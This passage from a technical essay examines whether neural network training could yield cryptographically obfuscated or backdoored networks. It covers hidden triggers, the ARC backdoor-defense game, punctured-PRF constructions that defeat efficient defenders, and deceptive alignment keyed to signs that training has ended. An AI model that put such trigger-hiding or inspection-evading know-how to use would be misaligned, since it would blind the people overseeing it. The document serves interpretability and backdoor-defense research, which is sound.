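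Even iO doesn't guarantee secrecy by itself. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could satisfy the definition of iO by converting every circuit to a canonical form, such as the smallest equivalent circuit. But one-way functions wouldn't exist. Constructions that hide something important therefore combine iO with one-way functions.

Jain and colleagues built iO from three assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. One is a version of learning parity with noise that works modulo a large prime. A quantum computer would break their construction, and they left open whether anyone could make it efficient enough to use. Practical attempts without security proofs have done badly. In a 2021 contest, participants submitted 97 obfuscated programs, and others broke all of them before it ended. If people who try to write unreadable programs fail this often, training seems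 less likely to produce one by accident. But those who broke the programs presumably knew what kind of secret to look for, and someone inspecting a network may not.

### Three imaginary networks

Suppose network A computes a pseudorandom function, network B computes an easy function through an obfuscated circuit, and network C behaves normally except on inputs that meet a condition no training example met.

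The PRF theorem rules out A as a result of fitting data, as long as the labels are the only source of information about the key. It doesn't rule out a network that computes some PRF of its own. For instance, the random starting weights could in principle contain a key, which the network could use without learning it from the data. But the loss wouldn't reward the network for using that key.

Network B decides whether a film review is positive. Ordinary networks learn this task easily, so the hardness theorems don't apply. The loss on any set of reviews depends only on the network's outputs, so B has the same loss as a readable network that computes the same function.

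No theorem about learnability alone could exclude B. If an efficient program learns to classify reviews, we can write a second program that runs the first and then obfuscates the resulting classifier. The second program is also an efficient learner, with the same accuracy. Even SGD could do this in principle, because Abbe and Sandon's specially initialized network can simulate any efficient learner, including one whose last step is obfuscation. A proof that training never produces B would have to use some property of ordinary starting weights, architectures or data.

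A PRF's labels fit only one key, but the labels for film reviews don't determine how B scrambles its internal values. One part of the network can scramble them in any way, as long as a later part unscrambles them. A harmless version of this is common in transformers, where some parts apply a matrix W₁ and then a matrix W₂. Replacing them with MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the output unchanged. Training from random weights reaches one of these equivalent versions without searching for a particular M.

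Linear algebra is enough to deal with this kind of scrambling. Strong obfuscation needs pairs of nonlinear steps that match exactly, and a half-built pair would presumably give wrong answers and raise the loss, so gradient descent would tend to move away from it. This is a plausible argument against B, but it concerns the path training takes, and the theorems about parities and PRFs don't establish it.

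Network C also classifies reviews, but it reverses its answer when the SHA-3 hash of the text begins with 128 zeros. The chance that at least one of 10^15 training texts meets this condition is about 3 in 10^24, so the loss is the same with or without the condition. An ordinary classifier agrees with C on all but a negligible fraction of texts, so C isn't hard to learn in the sense of the theorems.

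No training example rewards building C's condition, which is a reason to doubt that training would produce C. SHA-3 scrambles its input in 24 rounds, and gradient descent is unlikely to assemble a circuit for those rounds if the circuit never affects the loss. This argument fails if training builds the parts for another purpose. A language model might learn to compute a hash from worked examples, or to follow arbitrary written procedures, and C would then need only a short additional connection. Deceptive alignment doesn't require a hash, because its condition could be any sign that training is over. A model that reasons about its situation to do its work already has most of what it needs to recognise such a sign.

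### Whether training finds only learnable functions

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) generalizes the argument that excludes network A. A backdoor is a hidden rule for when a model should misbehave, and the inputs that satisfy it are its triggers. Kaneko considers attackers who can plant a rule only through the labels of training examples.

The proof is that the attacker's training procedure can be used to learn the rule. The learner runs the procedure on a labelled sample, then predicts whether a new input is a trigger by checking whether the resulting model misbehaves on it. If the model is wrong on at most 5% of triggers and at most 5% of other inputs, so is the learner. An attacker therefore can't plant a rule that no efficient learner can predict. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can also recover any planted rule by running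 the same procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, an input was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, it was a trigger if the sum of the 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 after reduction modulo 1,024. The defender trained the same base model to tell whether an input was a trigger. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing would give 50%.

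| Rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sum with secret weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models memorized many of the second rule's labels but learned nothing that carried over to new inputs. With 16 numbers, the problem is too small for its cryptographic hardness to matter, but it has a large SQ dimension, and training failed on it much as it does on large parities.

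Labelled triggers can be hard to obtain. In another experiment, an input counted as a trigger only if it contained all k secret strings. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker for every k from 1 to 10. When the defender had to find likely triggers by probing the model, the number of examples needed grew faster with k, and most runs with 10 strings failed. Probing would have no realistic chance of working on network C.

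In a narrow sense, training finds only functions from efficiently learnable classes. The functions that a training procedure reliably finds from labels form a class, and the procedure learns that class, but only for one distribution of inputs and to a certain accuracy. Computer scientists usually use "efficiently learnable" to mean PAC learnable, which is a stronger requirement. A PAC learner must reach any desired accuracy on every function in the class, for any distribution of inputs, in time that grows only polynomially.

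If the condition in network C depends on a secret key, the network is still as easy to learn on ordinary reviews as any other classifier, because the exceptions almost never occur. But on a distribution where half the inputs are exceptions, predicting its output can be as hard as predicting a PRF. A class that contains all such networks therefore isn't efficiently PAC learnable, even though each of them fits ordinary training data perfectly.

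Kaneko's result also does not help a defender read a network. Repeating the training produces new weights that compute roughly the same function and may be just as unreadable.

The result doesn't cover attackers who can influence training in other ways, such as by changing the weights directly or choosing the random numbers that training uses. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone with this kind of control can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the network can detect. An adversary who holds a secret has to plant such a backdoor, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar.

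### A game of hidden triggers

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies what a defender can do against an attacker who chooses the backdoored function directly. It models the problem as a game defined for a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws a random input x* from this distribution to serve as the trigger.
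3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the whole program and has to say which pair it is.

The trigger x* has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two similar functions that differ at x* and call either one the original, so nothing would distinguish the original from the backdoored function.

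If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With VC dimension d, a defender who plays optimally loses with probability roughly proportional to d·ε, up to a maximum of one half.

Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender runs the program on 200,000 random inputs and uses only those results to predict what the original function would output on the suspicious input. If the program is f*, the sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f* differs from f. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the program's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. The bounds in the proof imply that the defender wins about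 98% of games.

If ε is 1/1,000, the attacker wins as often as the defender. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of labels is possible, picks a pattern at random and changes one label. The new pattern is just as likely as the old one, so the defender can only guess.

The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights. ARC argues that ε should be small by comparison in practice, at least if the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. If ε were larger, the bad behaviour would show up often enough during training for gradient descent to remove it.

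The best general method of prediction takes exponential time. For an efficiently PAC-learnable class, the defender can use the efficient learner instead, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that every such class is efficiently defendable. This defence runs the program without inspecting its code, so obfuscation can't interfere with it. If network B had a backdoor with a random trigger, a defender could train new classifiers on B's outputs and compare their answers with B's.

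ARC doubts this would work against deceptive alignment, in which the model's own reasoning determines when it misbehaves. A classifier trained on a small sample avoids a random trigger because the sample probably doesn't contain it. But if something about the task and the training process favours deception, the new models could become deceptive too, and their vote would then agree with the model under inspection.

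### When reading the program helps

A defender can sometimes do better by examining how a program reaches its answer. For example, suppose the programs are decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and ε is 2^−50. A random input has less than a 0.05% chance of going through more than 20 questions, because each leaf that deep is reached by at most one input in two million.

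If f and f* give different answers on the trigger, they also differ on every other input that reaches the same leaf in each tree. The two paths together fix at most one bit per question, so they must have at least 50 questions in total. Otherwise f and f* would differ on more than a fraction 2^−50 of inputs. The path in f almost certainly has 20 or fewer, which leaves at least 30 for the path in f*. The defender can therefore report a backdoor whenever the given input's path has more than 25 questions. This takes a single run of the tree and no learning. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic.

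A small rewrite can defeat a simple check of this kind. Take the formula

f = x₃ AND x₄

and the backdoored version

f* = (x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃).

They differ only on the input 1110. With 100 bits, the corresponding formulas differ only on 99 ones followed by a zero. In the obvious version of f*, one part of the formula checks whether the first 99 bits are all 1. This almost never happens on random inputs, so a defender could watch for it. But Thomas Read found an equivalent formula with no such part. For four bits it is

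f* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

Every gate in Read's version receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, however many bits there are, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. Ordinary algebra turns the formula back into the obvious one, so it isn't obfuscated in the cryptographic sense. But it shows that a rare exception in a program can escape a reasonable inspection even if the program contains no secret key.

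### Why some programs defeat every efficient defender

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing in the game for polynomial-size circuits. Their attacker uses a pseudorandom function (PRF) whose key can be punctured. A punctured key computes the function correctly on every input except one, and gives an efficient reader no information about the function's value on that input.

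We can puncture the tree-based PRF of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali in this way. To hide the output for input 010, we give out the values at nodes 1, 00 and 011 and keep the root secret. Anyone with these values can compute every leaf except 010. For 128-bit inputs, 128 values are enough.

The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

- f computes the PRF with its full key.
- A middle program uses a key punctured at x*, with the correct output for x* written into the code.
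- f* uses the same punctured key, with the wrong output for x* written into the code.

f and the middle program compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable. The middle program and f* differ in a single stored bit. To someone who has only the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin toss, so an efficient reader can't tell whether the stored bit is right. The defender therefore can't distinguish f from f*, even though f* is wrong at x* and the defender knows which input to examine.

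In this construction the original function is itself a PRF, like network A, so training wouldn't find it from labelled examples. To defeat all efficient defenders, an attacker must use functions from a class that isn't efficiently learnable, because every efficiently PAC-learnable class is defendable. The difficulty of learning a function therefore limits what obfuscation can achieve here, but the limit concerns only the detection of random triggers. It doesn't make network B's code readable, and it doesn't apply to the variant of C with a secret key, which fits the training data without belonging to a PAC-learnable class.

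### How much of this could arise by accident

ARC thinks this exact construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. It considers an informal version much more plausible, because researchers still struggle to understand trained networks.

Even very small networks are a struggle to interpret. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Hilton (2026) reports in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* that such networks can be "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

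These networks are far too small to contain anything like SHA-3, which scrambles an internal state of 1,600 bits, so cryptography can't explain why they are hard to understand. More likely, training produces approximations that work well enough together but don't correspond to steps a person would choose. This supports the view that networks can be unreadable without any cryptographic structure, but is much weaker evidence for obfuscation-like computation.

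An algorithm might also be able to use an explanation that no person could follow. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations, written in a formal language, that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use such an explanation to estimate how the network behaves on average. Hilton proposes testing this approach by estimating a network's loss without running it on samples, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. He says that even this can be surprisingly hard for small networks. If researchers could do it reliably for large ones, human readability would matter less.

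The Fermat test, from number theory, is a short program that concealed something important although nobody designed it to. It checks whether a number n is prime by choosing another number a and calculating the remainder of a^(n−1) divided by n. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, the remainder is always 1. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also gives 1 for every a that shares no factor with it, for a different reason. The output doesn't indicate which reason applies, and until the 1970s nobody knew an efficient test that always distinguished primes from composites. The code had no secret key and anyone could read it, but understanding each step wasn't enough to separate the two cases. Mathematicians eventually found better tests, so this example shows only that analysis can lag behind a program.

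### What a record of training adds

The attacker in the impossibility proof must keep the original PRF key secret. A defender who had the key could compute the correct output for the given input and compare it with the program's output, which would match for f and differ for f*.

In ordinary training, no attacker destroys the key, and whoever trains the network can keep the data, the random numbers and the weights after every step. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested examining the data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. ARC now wants to turn the structure it finds this way into "advice", its term for extra information that helps an algorithm estimate the network's behaviour. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a network with a trillion weights would have a single explanation of roughly the same size, learned during training.

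Storing a record of training is a minor obstacle. Saving a trillion weights at two bytes each after every one of a million steps would take two million terabytes, but the code, the data and the random seeds are enough in principle to reproduce the run. Finding the secret information in that record is harder, because nothing labels it. In the proof, the defender knows that the key is a PRF key and how to use it, whereas in a training run the equivalent information might be spread across billions of small changes to the weights.

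How much the record helps also depends on how the network became unreadable. An obfuscator starts from a plain program, so a complete record of its work includes that program. This is true even of a network that imitates a learner and then an obfuscator, because the plain classifier has to be in its memory before the scrambling begins. But if gradient descent reached an unreadable network directly, the record might not contain a plain version. An inspector would then have to start from the random weights and explain each small change in turn.

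The experiments on sparse parities are somewhat encouraging, since Barak and colleagues could see the weights moving well before accuracy improved. But they already knew which function the network was learning, and the finished network was simple. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying a version of their game in which the defender knows more about how the attacker built the function. Even if defenders could win that version, this would not show that they could win when the record comes from gradient descent and contains no key to look for.

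## Simplicity or search: the two arguments compared

A record of training is useful only once a network exists. The simplicity and search arguments are attempts to predict what training will produce, and each needs three premises.

The simplicity argument:

1. Among the networks that fit the data, training favours those that carry out short programs.
2. An obfuscated program is longer than a plain program for the same task.
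3. Researchers can analyse short programs.

The search argument:

1. Gradient descent builds a structure only if partly built versions of it already lower the loss.
2. Partly built cryptographic structure doesn't lower the loss.
3. A network that resists every efficient analysis must contain cryptographic structure.

Without its third premise, neither argument reaches the conclusion that an inspector could understand the network.

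### Whether training favours short programs

Modular addition is some of the best evidence that training favours simple solutions. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small transformer that memorised its training data, 30% of the sums modulo 113, and much later switched to a trigonometric method. Both solutions fit the training data, so the fit can't explain the switch. The essay attributes it to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours one compact procedure over thousands of stored answers.

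Other functions fit the premise less well.

| | Gradient descent finds it | Gradient descent doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Addition modulo 113 (a line of code) | Parity of 50 secret bits among 100 (a line of code and 97 bits); PRF (a short public program and a 128-bit key) |
| Long description | Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes (about 166,000 bits) | A typical function on 100 bits (2^100 bits) |

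The random labels come from a 2017 experiment that the essay recounts. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of a standard set of photographs and found that an ordinary image classifier could still fit nearly all the shuffled labels.

A preference for short programs explains the result for addition. It is also compatible with the random labels, since no short program fits them and the network must use a long one. But it wrongly predicts that the network will learn the parity and the PRF. Search difficulty accounts for all four cells. A network can memorise labels one at a time, and each one lowers the loss a little. With a small modulus, each extra frequency in the trigonometric method also improves the predictions. A parity or a PRF has no such intermediate steps that improve the predictions.

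In the discussion under the essay, Furman compares SGD with an ideal Bayesian learner. The comparison shows that a preference for short programs achieves little without a search that can find them. The best-known ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It gives every possible program a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length. After each label, it discards the programs that predicted the label wrongly.

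Suppose that the public part of a PRF takes 5,000 bits to write down and the key takes 128. The right program starts with a weight of 2^−5,128. Programs that merely guess lose about half their combined weight with each label, so after somewhat more than 5,128 labels the right program outweighs all the others together. From then on, the learner predicts nearly every output. SGD stays at chance on the same labels, however many it sees in a realistic training run. Solomonoff induction succeeds only because it has unlimited time. The exact version is uncomputable, and the known approximations take exponential time or worse. (Furman puts the starting odds on a network's weights instead of on programs, but the contrast is the same.)

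A learner that could act on a preference for short programs would therefore learn a pseudorandom function whenever one generated the data. A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that photographs and prose don't come from pseudorandom functions. The argument only requires training to avoid a long program when a short one fits.

### Experiments with a ten-bit parity

An experiment by Singhal and colleagues tests that weaker claim. Their inputs had 100 bits. In one task, the label was the parity of ten secret bits. In a second, it was the parity of the 256 output bits of SHA-256, a standard hash function. The table gives accuracy on new inputs, where guessing would score 50%.

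| Method | Labelled examples | Ten-bit parity | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, trained from scratch | 200 | 50.3–51.3% | 49.8–51.0% |
| The same models, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 200 | 50.4–50.7% | 49.7–51.2% |
| A transformer with 75 million weights, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 50.7% | not tested |
| Genetic search over logical formulas | 200 | 54.0% | 49.0% |
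| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, predicting labels directly | 200 | 79.0% | 46.0% |
| Two agent systems using GPT-5-Thinking and tools to build trained predictors | 200 | 49.2–50.1% | 49.9–50.8% |
| GPT-5-Thinking without tools, proposing programs | 200 | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, proposing programs | 200 | 100% | 50.1% |

GPT-5-Thinking is a language model from OpenAI, and its tools let it write and run code.

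The 75-million-weight transformer fitted at least 99.8% of its 100,000 examples. The paper's figures imply that a program of about 100 characters also fits the examples, and that a learner that always returned the shortest fitting program would almost certainly be right on at least 99.5% of new inputs. The transformer was right on about half of them, so it had in effect stored a table of answers. Training does produce a needlessly long program when it can't find the short one.

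This failure was predictable, because by the majority-vote calculation for sparse parities, finding ten secret bits among about 100 would take around 9 × 10^15 examples. The same transformer reached 53.9% with only 20 input bits, but that result is less informative because another kind of network might have done better at that length. Paren found that MLPs benefit much more than transformers from extra data on large parities.

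The genetic search explicitly favored short programs. It built formulas from the input bits with NOT, XOR, AND and OR, and scored each by its accuracy on the examples minus a small penalty for size. It then combined and altered the best formulas for 80 generations. A ten-bit parity is a short formula in this language, but the search's accuracy still ended up close to chance. It tried at most about 40,000 formulas, a tiny fraction of the number of possible secret sets, and nearly correct formulas gave it no guidance.

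The recorded reasoning of GPT-5-Thinking with tools shows that it found the secret set by writing the examples as linear equations modulo 2 and solving them with Gaussian elimination. The method gives the model 100 of the 200 examples and uses the rest to choose among up to five programs the model proposes. A hundred random equations in 100 unknowns have a unique solution only 29% of the time, but they have at most four solutions more than 99% of the time. A wrong solution would typically contain about 50 bits, so the correct one, with ten, is easy to recognize.

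Without tools, the model found the parity of all 100 bits, which someone might guess by name, but it failed on the parity of three random bits and on the parity of ten. Prior knowledge that parities are natural short programs was therefore not enough, and the model needed to run an algorithm that combines examples. The agent systems had the same model and the same kind of tools, but they searched for predictors among standard machine-learning methods and did no better than chance.

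Elimination doesn't explain every success. In another task, the label was the parity of a string made by a simple rule, which replaced each input bit with left XOR (itself OR right), where left and right are the bit's neighbours. The model tried a linear rule, which failed, and then tested features such as the end bits and the number of times 01 or 10 occurs. This led it to an exact rule, one version of which is that the label is 1 when the last bit plus the number of 01s is odd. The 75-million-weight transformer learned this task almost perfectly from 100,000 examples with 20 input bits, but performed at chance with 25.

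A different search method made the parity easy to learn but did not help with SHA-256, where no method did reliably better than chance. The highest score was 54%, from a language model tested on only 100 inputs, and guessing often scores that high on such a small test. Yet one line of Python using a standard library can compute the labels, and a model that proposed this line could immediately confirm it against the examples. The examples contain no simpler pattern that would lead the model to SHA-256, so it would have to guess the whole rule.

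### Simplicity by another measure

A defender of the simplicity argument can accept these results and conclude that description length was the wrong measure of simplicity. Paren lists several others. For example, a function might count as simple if its decision boundary has few straight pieces, if it varies slowly, or if a small model can learn it. Researchers haven't agreed on one definition. Paren expects the measures to agree closely for most functions, except carefully constructed ones, which include parities.

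Sensitivity is a common measure of complexity for functions of bits. A function's sensitivity on a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the average over all inputs. The function can also be written as a weighted sum of parities, and its Fourier degree is the number of bits in the largest parity with a nonzero weight.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Fourier degree | Does ordinary training find it? |
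|---|---|---|---|
| First of 100 bits | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Majority of 101 bits | 8 | 101 | yes |
| Parity of 10 secret bits among 100 | 10 | 10 | no |
| Parity of 50 secret bits among 100 | 50 | 50 | no |
| PRF on 128 bits | about 64 | about 128 | no |

The PRF's average sensitivity must be close to 64, the value for a random function, because otherwise a distinguisher could detect a clear difference. Large parities and PRFs are therefore complex by both measures, even though their programs are short. If training favours low sensitivity, it should avoid them.

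Transformers favour functions with low sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence, including experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) in which transformers tended to learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time.

Hahn and Rofin gave a theoretical explanation in 2024. A transformer combines its inputs largely by averaging, so flipping one bit in 1,000 changes the average by about a thousandth. To change its answer by a fixed amount, the network has to magnify that difference. Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values to a standard spread, can magnify it if the values are almost equal beforehand, but few settings of the weights make them so.

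Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights and enough width for its depth almost surely has some inputs on which no single bit flip changes the answer. A parity has no such inputs, so the weight settings that compute a parity at every length have zero volume in the space of possible settings. In their experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training, and trained transformers failed on the full parity.

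The simplicity bias and the difficulty of search don't match closely enough to be the same thing, although these results suggest they could be. A sensitive function takes up little of parameter space, so training is unlikely to start near it and would have to search for it.

- Copying the first bit also lacks inputs of sensitivity 0, so the theorem applies to it as much as to parity. Kövér and colleagues' transformers nevertheless learned it reliably at moderate lengths.
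- The majority of 101 bits and a ten-bit parity have similar average sensitivities. The majority is easy to learn because every input bit correlates with it, while no single bit correlates with the parity.
- A staircase that ends in a ten-bit parity has the same Fourier degree as the parity alone but is far easier to learn.
- LSTMs have less of a bias towards low sensitivity, but Peters and colleagues report that they generally fail on sparse parities with more than 20 input bits. The lower bounds from statistical queries also apply whatever the network prefers.

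Peters and colleagues also found a case where the bias seems to matter by itself. They flipped some of the input bits during training, so that a wrong function could predict the noisy data about as well as the true one. Transformers could then get stuck on the wrong function, which the researchers attribute to the models' bias toward simple functions. Both functions had a low loss, so the result doesn't look like a failure to find a good solution, although training may have reached the simpler function first.

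Someone could keep adjusting the measure of simplicity until it agreed with every experiment. The end result would be "availability", which means how easily a network learns a feature. Paren uses the term to avoid choosing a definition of simplicity, but the claim that training finds available functions is true by definition. Furman agrees that networks are strongly biased towards simple functions, but warns that it takes care to say so without stating a tautology. The search argument could become circular in the same way, but researchers can calculate the SQ dimension, the leap or the initial gradient alignment before training.

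*Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests how to connect the two ideas without circularity. Programs that share parts might lie close together in weight space, with simple programs on the way to complex ones. Gradient descent would then reach the simple programs first. On this view, a parity is hard to learn because no simpler program leads towards it, while a staircase is easier because each term leads to the next. The essay calls the idea speculative, and nobody has yet defined precisely when two programs inside a network are neighbours.

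### What obfuscation adds to a program

The simplicity argument works better for network B, the obfuscated film-review classifier, which the hardness theorems don't cover. B is a long program, so a preference for short programs counts against it. Training can also easily find a plain classifier, so, unlike with the parity, we have no reason to expect it to end up with a long program.

One objection is that description length, strictly defined, is the same for B and its plain counterpart, because it is the length of the shortest program for a function and both networks compute the same function. The argument depends instead on the length of the program that the network actually carries out. The number of weights can't measure that length, because it is the same for every network of a given design.

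*Deep learning as program synthesis* points to a possible substitute. A neuron that never switches on has no effect, so its weights can take many values without changing the output. A network with many such neurons works like a smaller one. Programs that leave more weights free take up more of the space of possible weight settings, so training should be more likely to reach them. An obfuscated program would need particular values for many weights, so each version of it should take up very little of that space.

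But an obfuscator uses random bits, and each choice of these bits gives a different program. Suppose that every extra bit of length halves the odds that training produces a program, and that an obfuscator turns a 1,000-bit classifier into a 100,000-bit one. Each obfuscated version is then 2^99,000 times less likely than the plain program. But if the obfuscator uses 90,000 random bits, there could be 2^90,000 versions, and together they are only 2^9,000 times less likely.

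That factor still rules out obfuscation for all practical purposes. The penalty depends on the size of the fixed part of the method, here 9,000 bits, and known cryptographic obfuscators need complicated methods. Scrambling by a very simple method carries almost no penalty, which is why training readily produces scrambled versions of two successive matrices.

Small tricks also add little to a program's length. Thomas Read's formula, which hides a rare exception among ordinary-looking gates, uses six gates for four input bits, while the obvious version uses four. A preference for short programs is therefore strong evidence against full cryptographic obfuscation but weak evidence against a modest rewrite that defeats a particular inspection method. The calculation also assumes that training follows these odds, which nobody has shown for large networks.

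### Whether short programs are readable

Even if training finds the shortest program, researchers may not be able to read it. *Deep learning as program synthesis* adapts a thought experiment about neuroscientists who study the processor of an old games console. They can measure and disable individual transistors but don't have the source code or the design. One transistor might take part in keeping the score, drawing a figure and playing a sound, so their measurements would look disorganized even though the processor is running an orderly program.

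The essay uses this example to defend the view that networks learn programs. Networks may look disorderly because researchers examine individual neurons when the program is organised at some other level, in which case better tools might reveal it. But the same example counts against the third premise of the simplicity argument, because the games were short programs and the neuroscientists still couldn't read them. Short programs may even be harder to read, since one way to shorten a program is to use the same part for several unrelated jobs.

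### Ways around gradient descent

The search argument assumes that gradient descent has to find any structure that ends up in the network. Engineers usually start from pretrained weights, which the theorems about random starts don't cover. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, pretrained models fine-tuned on the parity did no better than models trained from scratch. But the experiments used small models and only 200 examples, so they are weak evidence about large models.

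GPT-5-Thinking solved the parity without changing its weights, which suggests that a network could acquire such a secret less directly. A model with tools could find the secret set and write out worked solutions for another model to train on. The intermediate results make the parity easy to learn, so gradient descent wouldn't have to learn it from inputs and labels alone. This wouldn't work for a secure PRF unless the first model had some other source of information about the key.

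The argument also covers only what is in the weights, while a language model with tools can write code and run it. When GPT-5-Thinking had to learn from examples which 100-digit numbers are prime, it wrote out the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method that programmers use to generate cryptographic keys. It recalled this method rather than discovering it from the labels. A model that has read enough code could reproduce a cipher in the same way, and possibly an obfuscator too. An AI system could therefore use cryptography that gradient descent would never have found from examples. But inspectors would have a better chance of noticing it, because a scrambled file looks more suspicious than a large block of weights.

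The premise that partly built cryptography doesn't lower the loss is well supported when the data contain only inputs and outputs. It can fail when the data include worked examples, or when training builds the necessary parts for another purpose, as with network C. Researchers can search the training data for worked examples, which is laborious but doesn't require understanding the weights. They have no comparable way to rule out parts built for another purpose, because they would need to know what the network's existing parts can do.

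### Unreadable without being cryptographic

The search argument's weakest premise is that only cryptographic structure could make every efficient analysis of a network fail. The classifier that memorised random labels contains no secret key or hash function, but no explanation of its answers can be much shorter than the 166,000 bits of labels, which gradient descent stored easily. Language models presumably store many unrelated facts in a similar way. An inspector can check such a fact against the training data, but only if they think to ask about it.

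A network might also contain many approximations that are neither stored facts nor steps of a simple algorithm. Gradient descent could find each one because each lowers the loss slightly, so the search argument gives no reason to expect them to be absent. The simplicity argument doesn't exclude them either. At best, it implies that training finds the shortest program that performs the task, and the shortest program for writing fluent prose in dozens of languages may be far too long for anyone to read.
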